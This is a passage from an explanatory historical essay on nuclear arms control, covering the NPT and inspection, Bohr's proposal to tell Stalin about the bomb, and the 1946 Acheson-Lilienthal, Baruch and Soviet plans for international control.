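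The US McMahon Act of August 1946, which ended most nuclear collaboration with Britain, helped push Britain into building its own bomb. A small group of ministers approved one in January 1947, and Britain tested it in October 1952. But in December 1945, before the Act, Prime Minister Clement Attlee had authorised a reactor to make plutonium, and his military chiefs already wanted a bomb. Continued collaboration might have delayed a separate British weapon or made it smaller, but ministers also wanted influence in Washington, which they thought only a British bomb would give them.

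The United States and Britain were close allies with a shared enemy, a common language and a joint committee, but they broke their written promise within two years of the war's end. A secret understanding between Roosevelt and Stalin would have faced the same Congress with far less goodwill behind it.

### Canada's reactor and India's explosion

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the Indian government promised that it would use the reactor and its products "for peaceful purposes only". The United States supplied the heavy water on similar terms. Canada had no right to inspect the reactor, which started up in 1960. India then built its own plant to separate plutonium from the used fuel.

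In 1971 Pierre Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, wrote to Indira Gandhi that Canada would regard a nuclear explosion using its material as a breach of the agreement, whatever India called it. She replied that there was no need to interpret the agreement for a hypothetical case. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from the reactor and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosive". Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days and ended it in 1976, but by then Indian engineers could manage without it.

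The Indian government never admitted breaking its promise, because the agreement did not define "peaceful". The second sentence of the imaginary 1939 clause, which bans any fission explosive, would have removed that excuse, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar ban. Even with clearer wording, Canada would not have known what was happening to the plutonium. Trudeau suspected the truth three years before India's nuclear test, but all he could do was write a letter.

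### Inspection and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in his Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. The nuclear powers would contribute uranium and other fissile material to a bank that would supply civilian projects around the world. The lecture notes *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (NuclearPolicy101, 2021) explain that he also wanted to limit the Soviet arsenal. The United States had far more material to give, so matching contributions might have kept the Soviet Union from accumulating enough bombs to destroy America's hundred largest cities.

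Soviet diplomats asked in 1954 how spreading reactors could reduce the danger when every reactor makes plutonium. American officials later found a sensible answer, and during the negotiations to create the IAEA their ambassador proposed that countries receiving the agency's help hand over their used fuel for safekeeping. India, the Soviet Union and several developing countries objected. Washington told the ambassador to give way because Eisenhower did not want to endanger the new agency and thought economical nuclear power was at least ten years off. The negotiators left the rule out even though they knew about plutonium, which nobody drafting a pledge in 1939 did.

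The IAEA began work in 1957, using inspectors to check what governments declared. Witnesses at congressional hearings in 1957 and 1958 said that up to 10 per cent of a country's nuclear fuel production might go unaccounted for even under strict inspection. They also said that inspectors would probably detect a diversion only after it had happened.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. Members that had already tested them promised not to share them and to "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards disarmament, with no deadline. Asterisk compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, more a signal than a barrier. France and China stayed out at first, as did most of the countries that worried the treaty's drafters: India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil.

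Governments strengthened the system after each shock. After India's test, countries that exported nuclear equipment agreed on a list of items they would sell only to buyers that accepted inspections. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had run a secret weapons programme, and the IAEA wrote an Additional Protocol that gives its staff wider access. About 140 countries have accepted it. Allies protected by the United States or the Soviet Union had less need for a bomb, and the threat of sanctions or air strikes made building one riskier. North Korea is the only country that joined the treaty without the bomb and later built one. It announced its withdrawal in 2003, before its first test.

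### The treaty after its 2026 review conference

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time running to agree on a final document. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the American delegation insisted on a sentence singling out Iran. Iran refused it and wanted the conference to condemn American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites that were under IAEA inspection. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called the result "disastrous for this regime". Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, writes that regional disputes also prevented agreement in 2015 and 2022, and thinks review conferences should not focus on them. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found the members divided over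 disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

The treaty remains in force, so the failed conferences matter less than what has happened to inspection in Iran. According to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Naharnet, inspectors have not reached the sites bombed in June 2025. They cannot account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. Such material should normally be checked every month. Inspectors were also due to visit a new enrichment plant on the day the bombing began, and they still do not know exactly where it is.

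Iran told the IAEA in November that talks on inspection could not proceed while the United States was threatening to attack, and it asked for assurances that nobody would misuse information about its programme. The trade-off between transparency and security is acute here, because a government that expects air strikes has a reason to hide its plants even if it is not building a bomb. Hiding them then gives its enemies a reason to assume that it is building one.

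In September the IAEA's members voted to send Iran's case to the Security Council. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, called for a review of whether to leave the treaty, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua (Diao and Shadati, 2026). The head of parliament's national security committee said deputies would quickly pass the necessary law if the leadership decided to leave, according to the Russian newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026). A member may lawfully withdraw on three months' notice, so the fourth premise holds only if each government continues to value the treaty more than its freedom to leave.

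### Did the treaty change anyone's mind?

Most members of the treaty have never tried to build a bomb, but that alone does not show that the treaty stopped them. Suppose that 80 of 100 countries have no interest in the bomb, 20 want one, and joining changes nobody's plans. If 76 of the uninterested countries and 4 of the others join, 5 per cent of the treaty's 80 members seek the bomb, compared with 80 per cent of the 20 countries outside it. This difference would make the treaty look extremely effective even though it had not changed any country's plans.

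Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this selection problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They compared members with non-members year by year, adjusting for each government's general willingness to join treaties, which they estimated from its country's record of joining other treaties. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

The correction is useful but incomplete, because a country can be willing to join treaties in general and still want nuclear weapons. Pakistan has joined many agreements, including the Biological Weapons Convention, but stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because India did. Few countries have ever sought a bomb, so a handful of disputed start dates for their programmes can also affect the result. Mark Bell's *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) tested many of the causes proposed by political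 scientists and found that most were poor predictors of which countries would seek nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Lupu give a fair reason to think the treaty had some effect of its own, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

The effect is most plausible for governments that want a bomb only if their neighbours get one. Such a government can safely give up the bomb if it has good evidence, some of it from inspections, that its neighbours have done the same. The treaty made the bomb harder to get and caused delay for a government determined to have one, like North Korea's. A government with no interest in the bomb gave up almost nothing by signing.

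### When promises held

The naval limits lasted without formal inspection, while Iraq cheated under IAEA inspection, so inspection alone does not explain which promises held. Promises lasted longer when rivals could see a breach coming and respond before the cheater gained an advantage, as with battleships, or could retaliate afterwards, as with gas in the Second World War. Outsiders had little chance to do either about the Soviet germ programme or India's plutonium. A nuclear pledge in 1939 would have given them similarly little chance, and a successful cheater would have gained more.

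Governments also promise most readily to give up weapons they do not want. Few generals in 1899 had plans for gas, and Nixon had already abandoned germ weapons when he signed the convention. Officials who doubted in early 1939 that an atomic bomb could be built might have signed a pledge not to build one for the same reason, but by the end of 1941 the British and American governments believed it could be built and wanted it.

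## Telling the Soviet Union before and just after the bomb was used

After the British and American governments decided to build a bomb, they could still have told their Soviet ally about it. Niels Bohr urged them to do so before they used it. He wanted what he called an "open world", in which governments would let one another see their research, industry and military preparations, so that each could be sure nobody was secretly making atomic bombs. Telling Moscow about the Manhattan Project would be the first step.

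### Bohr's argument

Early in 1943 Bohr, living in occupied Denmark, declined an invitation to join the British scientists because he thought nobody could build a bomb before the war ended. According to *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* (Aaserud, 2006), he changed his mind that autumn, when he escaped to London and learned how far the work had gone. After spending the first weeks of 1944 at Los Alamos, he wrote to Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British side of the project, about what the bomb would mean after the war.

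Bohr set out his case for Roosevelt in a memorandum dated 3 July 1944. Bohr (1950), in *Open Letter to the United Nations*, later published the political part, which amounts to this argument:

1. The bomb will completely change warfare, but the American lead will be temporary. The project has turned out smaller than expected, and physicists keep finding easier ways to make the materials.
2. A race prepared in secret would therefore threaten every country, including the one that started ahead.
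3. Customary controls cannot prevent such a race. Governments would have to exchange information and be open about their industry and military preparations.
4. No government would concede so much without a guarantee of common security in return.
5. Governments can find out whether the others would accept this trade only by raising it, and the best time is during the war, before anyone has finished a bomb.

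Bohr explained the urgency more fully in a second memorandum, in March 1945. If the Americans waited until they were well ahead, he wrote, their offer might look like "an attempt at coercion", which no great nation would accept. He added that they needed to reveal little at first and could keep the design of the bomb secret. The general physics was common knowledge, so they could ask each ally what it would do if that physics led to something exceptional.

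In the published passages, Bohr does not explain who would guarantee common security, what would happen to a country that cheated, or what the Americans should do if Stalin refused. In 1945 he added to his proposal a standing committee of experts and a right to supervise every major technical enterprise, industrial or military. He thought inspectors would then easily find bomb plants, which was reasonable when a plant looked like Oak Ridge. But he gave no specific reason to expect that Stalin would grant such a right. The Soviet government would have had to give up the most, because it kept far more of its industry secret than the American government did.

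### Churchill and Roosevelt

Bohr first reached Roosevelt through Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice who had found out about the project on his own. *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945* (Bernstein, 1975) quotes Frankfurter's account of his talk with Roosevelt, who said the problem "worried him to death" and let Bohr tell "our friends in London" that the president was eager to explore safeguards.

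In London Bohr found a letter inviting him to Moscow from Peter Kapitza, a Soviet physicist who had worked with Rutherford in Cambridge. Bohr and British intelligence suspected it might be a veiled invitation to join a Soviet bomb project, and together they wrote a polite refusal. Churchill met Bohr on 16 May 1944, three weeks before D-Day. Henry Dale, the president of the Royal Society, had feared that Bohr's vagueness and "inarticulate whisper" would keep him from making his case. Churchill barely let Bohr explain himself and talked about other matters with Frederick Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell.

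A clearer speaker would probably also have failed to persuade Churchill. According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, Churchill had already told Bush that Germany or Russia might win the race for the bomb and use it for blackmail. He wanted Britain and the United States to keep a monopoly after the war.

Roosevelt was much friendlier when he met Bohr on 26 August. He said he strongly appreciated Bohr's ideas, according to Aaserud, and promised to raise them with Churchill. But on 19 September the two leaders signed an aide-memoire at Hyde Park stating that the suggestion of informing the world about the bomb, with a view to international control, "is not accepted". The text, reprinted in the Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), also calls for enquiries to ensure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".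 Churchill told Cherwell that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

The leaders had rejected a broader proposal than the one Bohr made. He wanted to approach the Soviet Union, an ally, in confidence and make a public announcement only later.

### Whether Roosevelt was persuaded

According to CERN Courier, Roosevelt listened sympathetically and Churchill then prevailed. Some historians also believe that Roosevelt was sincere in August and changed his mind in September. Bernstein disagrees and thinks Roosevelt was practising "genial deception", a habit of sending visitors away happy.

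The documents support Bernstein. Aaserud's account shows what Roosevelt told Bohr, but not that he meant it. In June, after his first talk with Frankfurter and before he met Bohr, Roosevelt had agreed with Churchill to seek joint control of uranium and thorium ores, which would keep them from the Soviet Union. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) records what Roosevelt said at the White House on 22 September, without Churchill present, three days after signing the refusal. He still wanted a complete exchange with Britain after the war, was "very much disturbed" about security and asked whether Bohr was trusted. Roosevelt was therefore not persuaded in any way that affected policy, and Churchill probably had little to talk him out of.

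Roosevelt had not made a final decision about telling the Soviets. Bush wrote in his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), held by the Atomic Archive, that Roosevelt had asked whether to use the bomb against Japan or only as a threat. Bush thought the idea came from Bohr. In March 1945 Roosevelt told the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, that the time had come to tell the Soviets how far the work had gone. A few days later he told Henry Stimson, his secretary of war, that he would have to choose between secrecy and international control. He died four weeks later without having chosen.

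Bohr's ideas had meanwhile reached Bush garbled. Bush believed that Bohr wanted Britain and the United States to control the bomb and jointly keep the peace after the war. Bohr wanted almost the opposite, and Bush would have agreed with him had he known.

### The Bush-Conant memorandum

Bush left the White House alarmed. On 25 September he wrote to James Conant, in another *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), that an Anglo-American monopoly might drive Russia to make "extraordinary efforts" in secret and lead to a clash perhaps 20 years later. Stimson largely agreed, but he doubted that anyone could hold the president's attention long enough to discuss the subject thoroughly. Bush offered to draft something with Conant.

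Bush and Conant sent Stimson their memorandum on 30 September. Burr's summary of it in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005) lists warnings about hydrogen bombs, the limits of secrecy and a global arms race. Bush and Conant expected that the Soviet Union could build a bomb in three or four years. They proposed a free exchange of all scientific information under an international organisation, whose staff could enter any atomic laboratory, industrial plant or military facility in the world.

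This was close to Bohr's plan, and it came from the two men who oversaw American war research. But neither Bush nor Stimson ever forwarded it to Roosevelt. On 31 December Stimson told the president that the Russians were spying on the project, and that he still thought it essential not to confide in them without "a real quid pro quo". Roosevelt said he thought he agreed.

Bernstein suggests that the Americans had a reason to keep the bomb secret even though Moscow had already partly discovered it. Stalin could not raise the subject without admitting to espionage, but if the Americans told him officially, he could ask questions and demand a share.

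### The Interim Committee and the Chicago scientists

Truman learned the full scope of the project on 25 April 1945, less than two weeks after he became president. Stimson then formed the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials and scientists, to advise on the bomb and postwar atomic policy.

On 31 May, the committee discussed approaching the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, favoured a free exchange of information on peaceful uses. The army's chief of staff, George Marshall, agreed with him and suggested inviting two prominent Soviet scientists to watch the first test, according to the Nuclear Museum. Bush and Conant wanted to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, and they expected the Soviets to build their own in about four years. Groves expected it to take them twenty, partly because he thought they lacked uranium.

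James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, sided with Groves. He feared that if the Americans told Stalin anything, even in general terms, Stalin would ask to join the partnership, and that refusing would be awkward because Britain was already in it. The committee endorsed secrecy. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years and three months later, almost exactly when Bush and Conant had predicted.

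On 6 June Stimson and Truman discussed what to demand from the Soviet Union in return for admitting it to any atomic partnership. Both had been thinking of settlements in Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria. Bohr, by contrast, had wanted to raise the subject of the bomb with the Soviet Union to build trust.

Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory were meanwhile trying to change the plan to bomb Japan without warning. James Franck, a Nobel laureate, chaired a committee there that included Leo Szilard. The Franck Report, which reached Stimson's office in mid-June, argued that an arms race would start in earnest no later than "the morning after our first demonstration" of the bomb. It said a surprise attack would make international control much harder, and recommended exploding the bomb in a desert or on a barren island instead.

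Stimson's assistant passed this proposal to the Interim Committee's scientific panel, whose members were Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. The panel could not think of a demonstration likely to end the war, but it advised telling the main allies about the bomb before using it. On 21 June the Interim Committee reversed itself and recommended that Truman tell the Soviets, if a suitable opportunity arose at the coming Allied conference, that the United States was working on the weapon and expected to use it against Japan. The committee said he might add that he hoped to discuss later how to make it "an aid to peace".

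Szilard made a last attempt on 17 July, the day after the New Mexico test, with a petition that about 68 project scientists signed. It warned of an arms race and asked Truman to publish detailed surrender terms for Japan. Truman had already left for Europe and never saw it.

### Truman's remark at Potsdam

Truman met Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam, outside Berlin, in the second half of July. On 24 July, as a session broke up, he walked over to Stalin without his interpreter and mentioned that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin replied that he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan.

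Truman did not tell Stalin that the weapon was atomic, and he left out the committee's suggestion about later talks. John McCloy, an assistant secretary of war, recalled in a 1965 newspaper report preserved by Papers Past that Stalin's calm "let everybody down terribly". Byrnes always believed that Stalin had not understood what Truman meant. Bernstein thinks Stalin did understand, citing the memoirs of the Soviet marshal Georgy Zhukov.

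Bernstein offers three explanations for Truman's vagueness, and all three may be true. Truman probably wanted to delay the Soviet attack on Japan, or even make it unnecessary, and clear news of the bomb might have hurried Stalin. He may also have thought the bomb would impress Moscow more without advance warning. And he had not decided on a postwar policy for atomic energy, so he did not want Stalin asking about it.

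Stimson watched the Soviet delegation at Potsdam and wrote to Truman that no control organisation could work if it relied on a country run by secret police. He wondered whether the United States dared share atomic secrets with such a government under any system.

### Stimson's change of mind

Seven weeks later Stimson had decided that waiting for the Soviet Union to become freer would make things worse. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) warned on 11 September that relations might be "irretrievably embittered" if the Americans kept negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip". He thought it mattered much less whether the Soviet Union needed four years or twenty to build its own bomb than whether it would be a willing partner by then.

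Stimson proposed that the United States, after talking to Britain, make Moscow a direct offer. The Americans would stop making and improving bombs if the British and Soviets agreed to do the same. They would impound the bombs they already had if all three governments promised never to use a bomb unless all agreed. The three might also share the commercial benefits of atomic energy. He wanted to settle this before bringing in France, China and the United Nations, because he expected the Soviets to ignore a plan that came out of a debate among many small countries.

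Stimson was offering much more than Bohr's first step, since the Americans would have given up an advantage they already held. He admitted he was gambling on Soviet good faith. He did not mention inspectors, so the Soviets could have continued their own work in secret, and they could not have checked that American production had stopped.

Truman's cabinet discussed the idea on 21 September, and he asked those present for their views in writing. Patterson supported Stimson in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. He reasoned that the American monopoly would last twenty years at most and pointed out that nobody was recommending that the United States show the Russians how to make a bomb. Dean Acheson, the acting secretary of state, told Truman that secrecy was futile and dangerous, according to the description of his memorandum in the *Papers of Harry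 S Truman*. James Forrestal, the secretary of the navy, led the opposition and doubted that Washington could buy Soviet goodwill.

Truman took a slower route and consulted Britain and Canada first. In early November, a week before those talks opened, Byrnes asked Bush for a policy paper. Bush's plan, as the Department of Energy describes it, had three stages: open laboratories, then an exchange of industrial knowledge with inspection, and finally an agreement to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. Bush wanted to invite the Soviet Union to help propose a United Nations agency for this. The United States never made the direct offer to Moscow that Stimson had considered the most important part of his plan.

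### What Moscow already knew

Soviet intelligence had followed the bomb project almost from the start. In the autumn of 1941 its agents in London obtained the main conclusions of the MAUD report. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who worked with Peierls in Birmingham, began passing secrets to the Soviets the same year and moved to Los Alamos in 1944. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, independently offered them his help. In June 1945 Fuchs gave his courier a description of the plutonium bomb, about a month before the Americans tested it.

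The Soviet bomb of 1949 closely followed that design. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme one to two years. Soviet physicists learned from it which methods worked, but they still had to find uranium, build reactors and separate the plutonium.

Soviet officials also sought information from Bohr. In November 1945, after he had returned to Copenhagen, they sent the physicist Yakov Terletsky to him with a list of technical questions and a letter from Kapitza. Bohr gave general answers that added little to the official history Smyth had published in August, and he told Western officials about the visit. The suspicion that he would leak secrets to the Russians, which had helped discredit him in 1944, turned out to be wrong.

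Since Stalin already knew about the project, Roosevelt or Truman would have given away very little by telling him. Their secrecy gave him a reason to distrust them that they could not see, because he knew for years that his two main allies were building the most powerful weapon of the war together and hiding it from him. But he was also hiding his own bomb programme and stealing their secrets, so he had reasons for distrust unrelated to Roosevelt's silence.

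### How much a disclosure could have changed

The historian Martin Sherwin, whom Bernstein quotes, argues that even if Roosevelt was really worried about the bomb's effect on relations with Moscow, he made no effort to explore whether the Soviets would cooperate. That is hard to dispute. Bohr's defenders often go further and argue that an early approach might have prevented the arms race, which is much less certain.

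A made-up example helps to separate the two claims. Suppose Stalin thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the Americans sincerely want to share control of the bomb. Sincere leaders would tell him about it 90 per cent of the time. Insincere ones would do so 60 per cent of the time, because it costs them little. By Bayes' rule, his estimate that they are sincere changes as follows:

- If they tell him, it rises from 30 to 39 per cent (0.27 / 0.69).
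- If they say nothing, it falls to about 10 per cent (0.03 / 0.31).

In this example, Stalin's trust rises only a little after a courteous disclosure but falls a lot after silence, so both sides of the argument can be partly right. Stimson's offer would have been more convincing, because insincere leaders would rarely stop making bombs. If only 5 per cent of them would, Stalin's estimate rises to 89 per cent. That assumes he could verify that production had stopped, which would have required inspectors.

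More trust would not necessarily have made either government give up the bomb. Bohr wrote that an approach to Moscow should not get in the way of the project's military aims, so he expected the Americans to finish the weapon and perhaps use it. Even if they had told Stalin about it first, he would still have faced an ally with a bomb he did not have, and he had restarted his own programme in 1943. Even American officials who favoured international control wanted to keep the technical secrets until that control was in place.

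Bohr's argument is strongest on timing. Talks that began after his meeting with Roosevelt in August 1944 would have started almost two years before the United States and the Soviet Union presented their plans to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. The Soviet Union would still have needed American help against Germany, and neither country would have had a bomb. The talks would soon have reached Bohr's demand that Stalin open his factories and military sites to foreigners, and Stalin might well have refused. If he had, Roosevelt would have learned by early 1945 what stood in the way of an agreement, with time to try other terms before Hiroshima.

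## The 1946 plans for international control

Truman never made Moscow the direct offer that Stimson had urged, but within a year of Hiroshima the American and Soviet governments had each put a written plan before the United Nations. Any such plan had to specify what to forbid, who would own the nuclear plants, who would inspect them, who would punish violations, and in what order each country would make concessions. The two governments disagreed on nearly all of these points, most stubbornly on punishment and the order of concessions.

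### From Washington to Moscow

Vannevar Bush's plan of November 1945 had three stages, and he meant each one to test Soviet good faith before the United States risked anything more. On 15 November Truman, Attlee and Mackenzie King announced a similar policy. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, Wu (1972) explains that they promised to share basic science with all countries but to withhold industrial knowledge until safeguards existed. They also asked the United Nations to set up a commission.

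Byrnes took the idea to Moscow in December, where he met the Soviet and British foreign ministers, Vyacheslav Molotov and Ernest Bevin. The Soviets accepted a commission but obtained a clause making it answerable to the Security Council on security matters. Any of the five permanent members could veto the Council's decisions, so the clause gave Moscow a way to block an outcome it opposed from the start.

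The General Assembly adopted the ministers' text on 24 January 1946 without a dissenting vote. The Assembly instructed the new UN Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) to propose ways of exchanging scientific information, confining atomic energy to peaceful uses, removing atomic weapons from national arsenals, and protecting complying states by "inspection and other means". The commission was to work in stages, each building confidence for the next, but the text did not specify which stage should come first.

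### Why a ban with inspectors was not enough

Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare the American position. Its other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and McCloy. The committee gave the detailed work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power and dam-building corporation. Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist among them, and the other three were executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies.

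Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) spent seven weeks on *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They started with the obvious solution, in which governments promise not to make bombs and international inspectors check that they comply, but unanimously decided that it offered no prospect of security.

Part of their reasoning was practical. Inspectors would have to watch every step from the mine onwards, because most steps are needed to produce nuclear power as well as bombs. A single diffusion plant, which separates uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers, would need about 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists worked. Few able scientists would want such a dreary job, and inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fail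 to recognise new methods of making a bomb.

The consultants thought rivalry was an even greater problem. If every government could mine uranium and run reactors, each would build up its capacity in case the others cheated. Inspectors would then have to judge what a government intended to do with a lawful plant.

An example with invented numbers shows how hard that is. Inspectors watch 100 national plants, one of which is diverting material. They have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the diversion, but muddled records also lead them to suspect 5 per cent of the other 99 plants. They can expect about five false alarms, and any one alarm has only about a 15 per cent chance of being genuine. No government would go to war, or even break off trade, on such weak evidence.

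### The Atomic Development Authority

The consultants proposed taking the dangerous work away from governments. They called an activity dangerous if it helped solve one of the three main problems in making a bomb: finding the raw material, turning it into plutonium or uranium-235, and building the weapon. An international Atomic Development Authority would have a monopoly on all such work. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium deposits, run the refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and conduct all research on atomic explosives.

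International control was conceivable because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can be turned into bomb material, but only with uranium to start the process. Rich deposits of both seemed fairly rare, so a body that controlled the ores would control everything made from them.

Governments and private companies could still do safer work under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and eventually operate some power stations, all with material leased from the Authority. The Authority's engineers would visit to give advice and would notice anything odd while there.

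Under this system, a national uranium mine would be a breach whatever its owner meant to do with the ore. The consultants called opening one a "red light". False alarms would largely disappear, since inspectors who found an unlicensed reactor would not need to work out what it was for.

Inspectors would still have to find any secret weapons effort. Barnard and colleagues believed that nobody could hide the whole effort from mine to bomb, though they admitted that it was "not a law of nature" that enrichment plants had to be huge. The gas centrifuge soon made smaller plants possible. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might put its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to let inspectors in. The consultants offered this only as an idea to explore, and did not say what would happen if the government refused.

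### Spreading the plants

Every plant the Authority owned would stand on some country's territory, and a token guard could not stop that country's army from seizing it. The consultants therefore wanted to distribute plants and stockpiles so that no country could gain an advantage by seizing those within its borders, since the others would have similar plants within theirs.

Baruch later estimated that a country could make a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Other countries would have about as long to respond. This arrangement would have protected them against a surprise monopoly, but it would have done little to prevent an arms race after a breakdown, because several governments would have had working reactors and stocks of material within reach, and good reason to build bombs quickly.

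The balance also depended on alliances. If the Authority had given each permanent member of the Security Council an equal share, the Soviet Union would have had one share, and the United States, Britain, France and China would have had four between them. Soviet planners had reason to count those four shares together, even though American planners could call the arrangement a balance among nations.

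### Denatured fuel

The consultants relied on "denaturing" to leave governments and companies some part in nuclear power. The Authority would mix its fissile material with another isotope, a form of the same element with a different weight, so that the mixture would work in a reactor but not in a bomb. They calculated that about half of all atomic power could then be in national or private hands. If a government diverted the fuel from one such power station, it would need about two or three years to make a small number of weapons.

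For uranium the idea was partly sound. Uranium-235 diluted with enough uranium-238 will not explode, but a government can enrich it again. By the standard formula for separation work, enriching uranium from 20 to 90 per cent uranium-235 takes about a tenth of the work of enriching natural uranium to 90 per cent. A government with a store of leased fuel at 20 per cent could therefore cheat with a much smaller illegal plant.

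Contrary to the hope, diluting plutonium with the isotope plutonium-240 does not prevent its use in a bomb. Barnard and colleagues had warned that new discoveries might move the line between safe and dangerous work, but they underestimated how much material would turn out to be dangerous.

The government published the report on 28 March, and by 9 April public questions about denaturing had led Groves to convene leading project scientists to assess how much safety it provided, according to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Without reliable denaturing, the Authority would have had to run far more of the world's nuclear power itself or lease out plutonium that governments could use in bombs.

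### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised presidents since the First World War, to present the American plan. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech to the UNAEC on 14 June, kept the Authority, the licences and the distribution of plants around the world. Baruch told the delegates that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing.

The consultants had set no penalties for a breach, which they expected other countries to notice in time to act. Baruch's main addition was to have the treaty fix penalties in advance for five offences: having or using a bomb, having material fit for one, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. No country could use its veto to protect an offender. He also suggested holding individuals responsible, as the Allies were then doing with Nazi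 leaders at Nuremberg.

Baruch was less strict about mines than the consultants, who had proposed ownership or leases. He asked for "dominion" over uranium and thorium, with the form of control depending on the deposit, and wanted to interfere as little as possible with existing private, corporate and state arrangements. Private companies might therefore have kept mining under the Authority's supervision. That would have pleased mine owners but weakened the consultants' best idea, because inspectors would again have had to check where ore from lawful mines was going.

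The Acheson-Lilienthal Report had already proposed an early survey of raw materials, including the Soviet Union's, another feature often credited to Baruch. In the report, Barnard and colleagues called control of raw materials "the first job that the Authority must undertake".

### The Soviet draft

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later, on 19 June. His proposed treaty, the UN's *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), was three pages long. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that June, governments would outlaw the making and use of atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months, and pass laws within six months to punish violations severely. Gromyko also proposed that the commission work on the control of peaceful uses, but the ban could take effect before that work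 was finished.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on atomic bombs | Part of a wider system, at a stage to be negotiated | Once controls and penalties are in force | First step |
| American bombs | No longer in national hands when the plan is complete | Disposed of under the treaty once controls work | Destroyed within three months |
| Uranium mines | Authority owns or leases them | Authority has "dominion", in varying forms | Remain national |
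| Dangerous plants | Authority owns and runs them | Authority manages them and owns their product | Remain national |
| Checking | Surveys, licences and the Authority's own staff | Much the same, with guaranteed access | No inspectors in the ban itself |
| Punishment | No penalties laid down | Fixed penalties, no veto | National laws, and Security Council sanctions subject to the veto |

Critics objected, in the Otago Daily Times' *Soviet's Proposal* (1946), that the Soviet draft would ban atomic weapons without simultaneous inspection, and without sanctions unless the Security Council approved them. Gromyko replied on 31 July that the Council could punish violators. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he also said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, which could not guarantee peace without cooperation among nations.

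The consultants had also doubted that inspection could work on its own, but they had proposed something stronger. Gromyko's ban resembled the imaginary pledge of 1939, except that one of the parties now had bombs to destroy. The United States could not have checked whether Soviet scientists were building a bomb, and Soviet officials would have had to take the Americans' word that they had destroyed all of theirs.

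### Who gives up what first

The American plan would have come into force over several years. Acheson's committee expected the Authority to take over raw materials first, then industrial plants, and finally explosives. The United States would release its secrets to match. The negotiators would settle the exact timetable, but in outline each step would have involved the following:

| Step | The United States gives up | The Soviet Union gives up | Position if the plan collapsed here |
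|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Theory needed to understand the plan | Little | The United States has its bombs and plants. A Soviet programme might have gained up to a year. |
| Authority begins work on raw materials | Most remaining scientific secrets, and control of its ore | Secrecy about its uranium, control of its ore, and the power to keep foreign geologists out | The United States has its bombs and plants, and knows where Soviet uranium is. |
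| Authority takes over industrial plants | Industrial know-how, and control of Oak Ridge and Hanford | Control of any plants it has built | Plants exist in several countries. The United States may still have bombs. |
| Authority takes over explosives | Bomb designs, its weapons laboratory and any remaining bombs | Its own work on a bomb | Neither country has bombs, and both have plants within reach. |

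The Soviet draft almost reversed this order. The United States would have destroyed its bombs within three months, before any foreigner had inspected a Soviet mine. If the talks on control had then collapsed, the Americans would still have known how to make more bombs, but they would have lost their arsenal without learning anything about Soviet work.

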